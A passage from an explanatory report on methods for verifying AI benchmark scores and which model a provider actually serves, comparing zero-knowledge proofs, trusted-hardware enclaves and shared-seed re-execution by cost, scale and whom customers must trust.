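A gap in the implementation can weaken the result. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for proving a bank's fair-lending figures, uses the same software toolkit as South and colleagues. Its current version has no separate commitment to the weights, so an examiner can confirm that some set of weights produced the figure but can't match those weights to any the bank discloses separately.

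### Trusted hardware

A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is a sealed area of a computer that protects its memory even from the machine's operator. The chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign an *attestation*, a statement of which software the enclave has loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to run benchmarks:

1. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement that covers both.
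2. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer uploads its encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads encrypted questions and scoring code.
3. The enclave runs the benchmark and publishes the score in a public log, with signed fingerprints of the weights, the code and the questions.
4. To serve customers, an enclave loads the model only if its fingerprint matches the log. It signs each reply together with the prompt, the model's fingerprint and the score.

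Because neither side sees the other's files, an evaluator such as ARC Prize could test a closed model without sending the developer its private tasks in readable form.

The prototype was expensive because Amazon's enclaves have no GPU. Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave. The uncompressed model cost $0.12 on an ordinary GPU, so the enclave was about 48 times as expensive. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but that compares an ordinary CPU with the GPU. At the enclave's speed of 1.84 tokens per second, 198 answers of 10,000 tokens each would take more than 12 days. The compressed model also scored 51.4% on a sample of MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one, so its attested score would be a poor guide to the original's.

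Most of this overhead isn't inherent to enclaves. Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on one H100, a GPU with its own enclave features. The protection reduced tokens per second by 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with one. But 8 billion parameters is small for a commercial model. The largest models need several GPUs, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the protection didn't extend across them.

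This approach requires trusting the chip maker, because anyone with its signing keys could sign a false statement. In the prototype, Amazon provides both the hardware and the data centre. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats its H100 protection covers. That exclusion matters when developers run their own servers, because they have physical access to the chips. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' hardware so that readers can choose which maker to trust, but then one broken enclave would be enough to leak the weights.

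### Repeating the run with a shared seed

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) checks replies by running the model again. A *seed* is a number that determines the whole sequence of "random" numbers a service uses to choose tokens. If the provider and the checker use the same seed, they should choose nearly the same tokens.

The checker feeds the prompt and the finished reply into a trusted copy of the model. For each position in the reply, it calculates

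z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

where ℓ_i is the model's score for token *i*, T is the temperature and g_i is the random number from the shared seed. The service should have chosen the token with the highest z. If the highest value is 8.0 and the provider's token has 7.9, rounding could explain the difference. A value of 5.0 would be suspicious. The checker averages these gaps over many tokens.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in the tests, and the method detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the two sides used different hardware. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was hard to distinguish from the normal differences between two types of GPU.

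DiFR requires the checker to hold the weights, so customers can't use it on a closed model. The developer could use it to look for faults in its own service, or a regulator or an evaluator working inside the company could run it, but customers would have to trust whoever did. The checker should also compare the weights with the published fingerprint. Otherwise, the developer could supply a weaker model as the reference and serve the same one to customers.

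| Method | Largest model tested | Overhead | Whom a customer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | 400 billion parameters | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | Authors of the checking software |
| Proof without zero knowledge (Sable) | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times the computing time | Authors of the checking software |
| Enclave without a GPU | 8 billion, compressed | About 48 times the cost of an ordinary GPU | Amazon |
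| Enclave on a GPU | 8 billion | 3% to 15% fewer tokens per second | NVIDIA |
| Shared seed (DiFR) | At least 30 billion | None for the provider; one pass through the model for the checker | Whoever holds the weights and runs the check |

### What a valid proof establishes

A valid proof shows that a model with a specific fingerprint gave specific answers to a set of questions. South and colleagues point out that the proof is only as useful as the evaluation behind it, so a proven score may still not measure what the developer claims.

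A proof of a score on GPQA Diamond wouldn't rule out contamination either, because the questions were public before current models were trained. But if the developer committed to the model by publishing its fingerprint before anyone wrote the questions, those questions can't have been in the training data.

A developer could also prove a lucky result. If chance variation between runs has a standard error of 1.1 points, the best of 16 runs will be about 2 points above the average. The proof for that run would still be valid. To prevent this, the developer would have to publish the prompt, settings, seeds and number of runs before starting. In agentic tests, a proof of the model's replies doesn't show that the tools worked or that the test suite marked the code correctly.

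Proof of a benchmark score doesn't show which model answers later requests. To show that, the provider has to attach a proof or an attestation to each reply. Either would have shown which answers came from Claude Fable 5 and which came from its fallback, Claude Opus 4.8.

South and colleagues propose two ways to make proofs of customer replies more practical. The provider can send the reply immediately and the proof later, or customers can challenge only some replies. If a provider used the wrong model for 10% of requests, a customer who challenged 30 randomly chosen replies would have a 96% chance of catching it:

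1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

If proving a reply takes 72 times as much GPU time as generating it, proving 1% of all replies would increase a provider's GPU use by 72%. Proving one in a thousand would add about 7%, which seems reasonable for a high-risk use such as medical advice. The provider must not know in advance which replies customers will challenge.

### Use by leading developers

As of early December 2026, no leading developer is known to publish benchmark scores with a zero-knowledge proof or hardware attestation. Anthropic has released FlashProve as a research prototype and demonstrated it on Meta's model, not on Claude. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes enclaves mainly as a way to protect customers' data and the company's weights. According to noze, the evidence production services can currently offer an auditor is a log, and Amazon Bedrock doesn't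 record requests unless the customer turns logging on.

Developers have some reason to prove which model version is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes such proof as technically feasible and commercially useful, partly because it could help a developer detect tampering by its own staff.

To verify closed models' scores, zero-knowledge proofs would have to handle long replies and random sampling at a lower cost. Enclaves would have to work across many GPUs, and according to Cai and colleagues, providers would also need to open their serving software to inspection. Regulators or large customers may also have to demand such evidence, since a developer whose scores people already accept gains little from paying for it.

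Developers could publish a fingerprint of the weights beside each score, and another for the model behind each endpoint, at very little cost. Customers would have to trust the fingerprints, but an evaluator with access to the servers could check them. Had OpenAI done this, customers could have compared the fingerprints from December 2024 and April 2025 and seen that the o3 they could buy was not the model that had scored 25% on FrontierMath.
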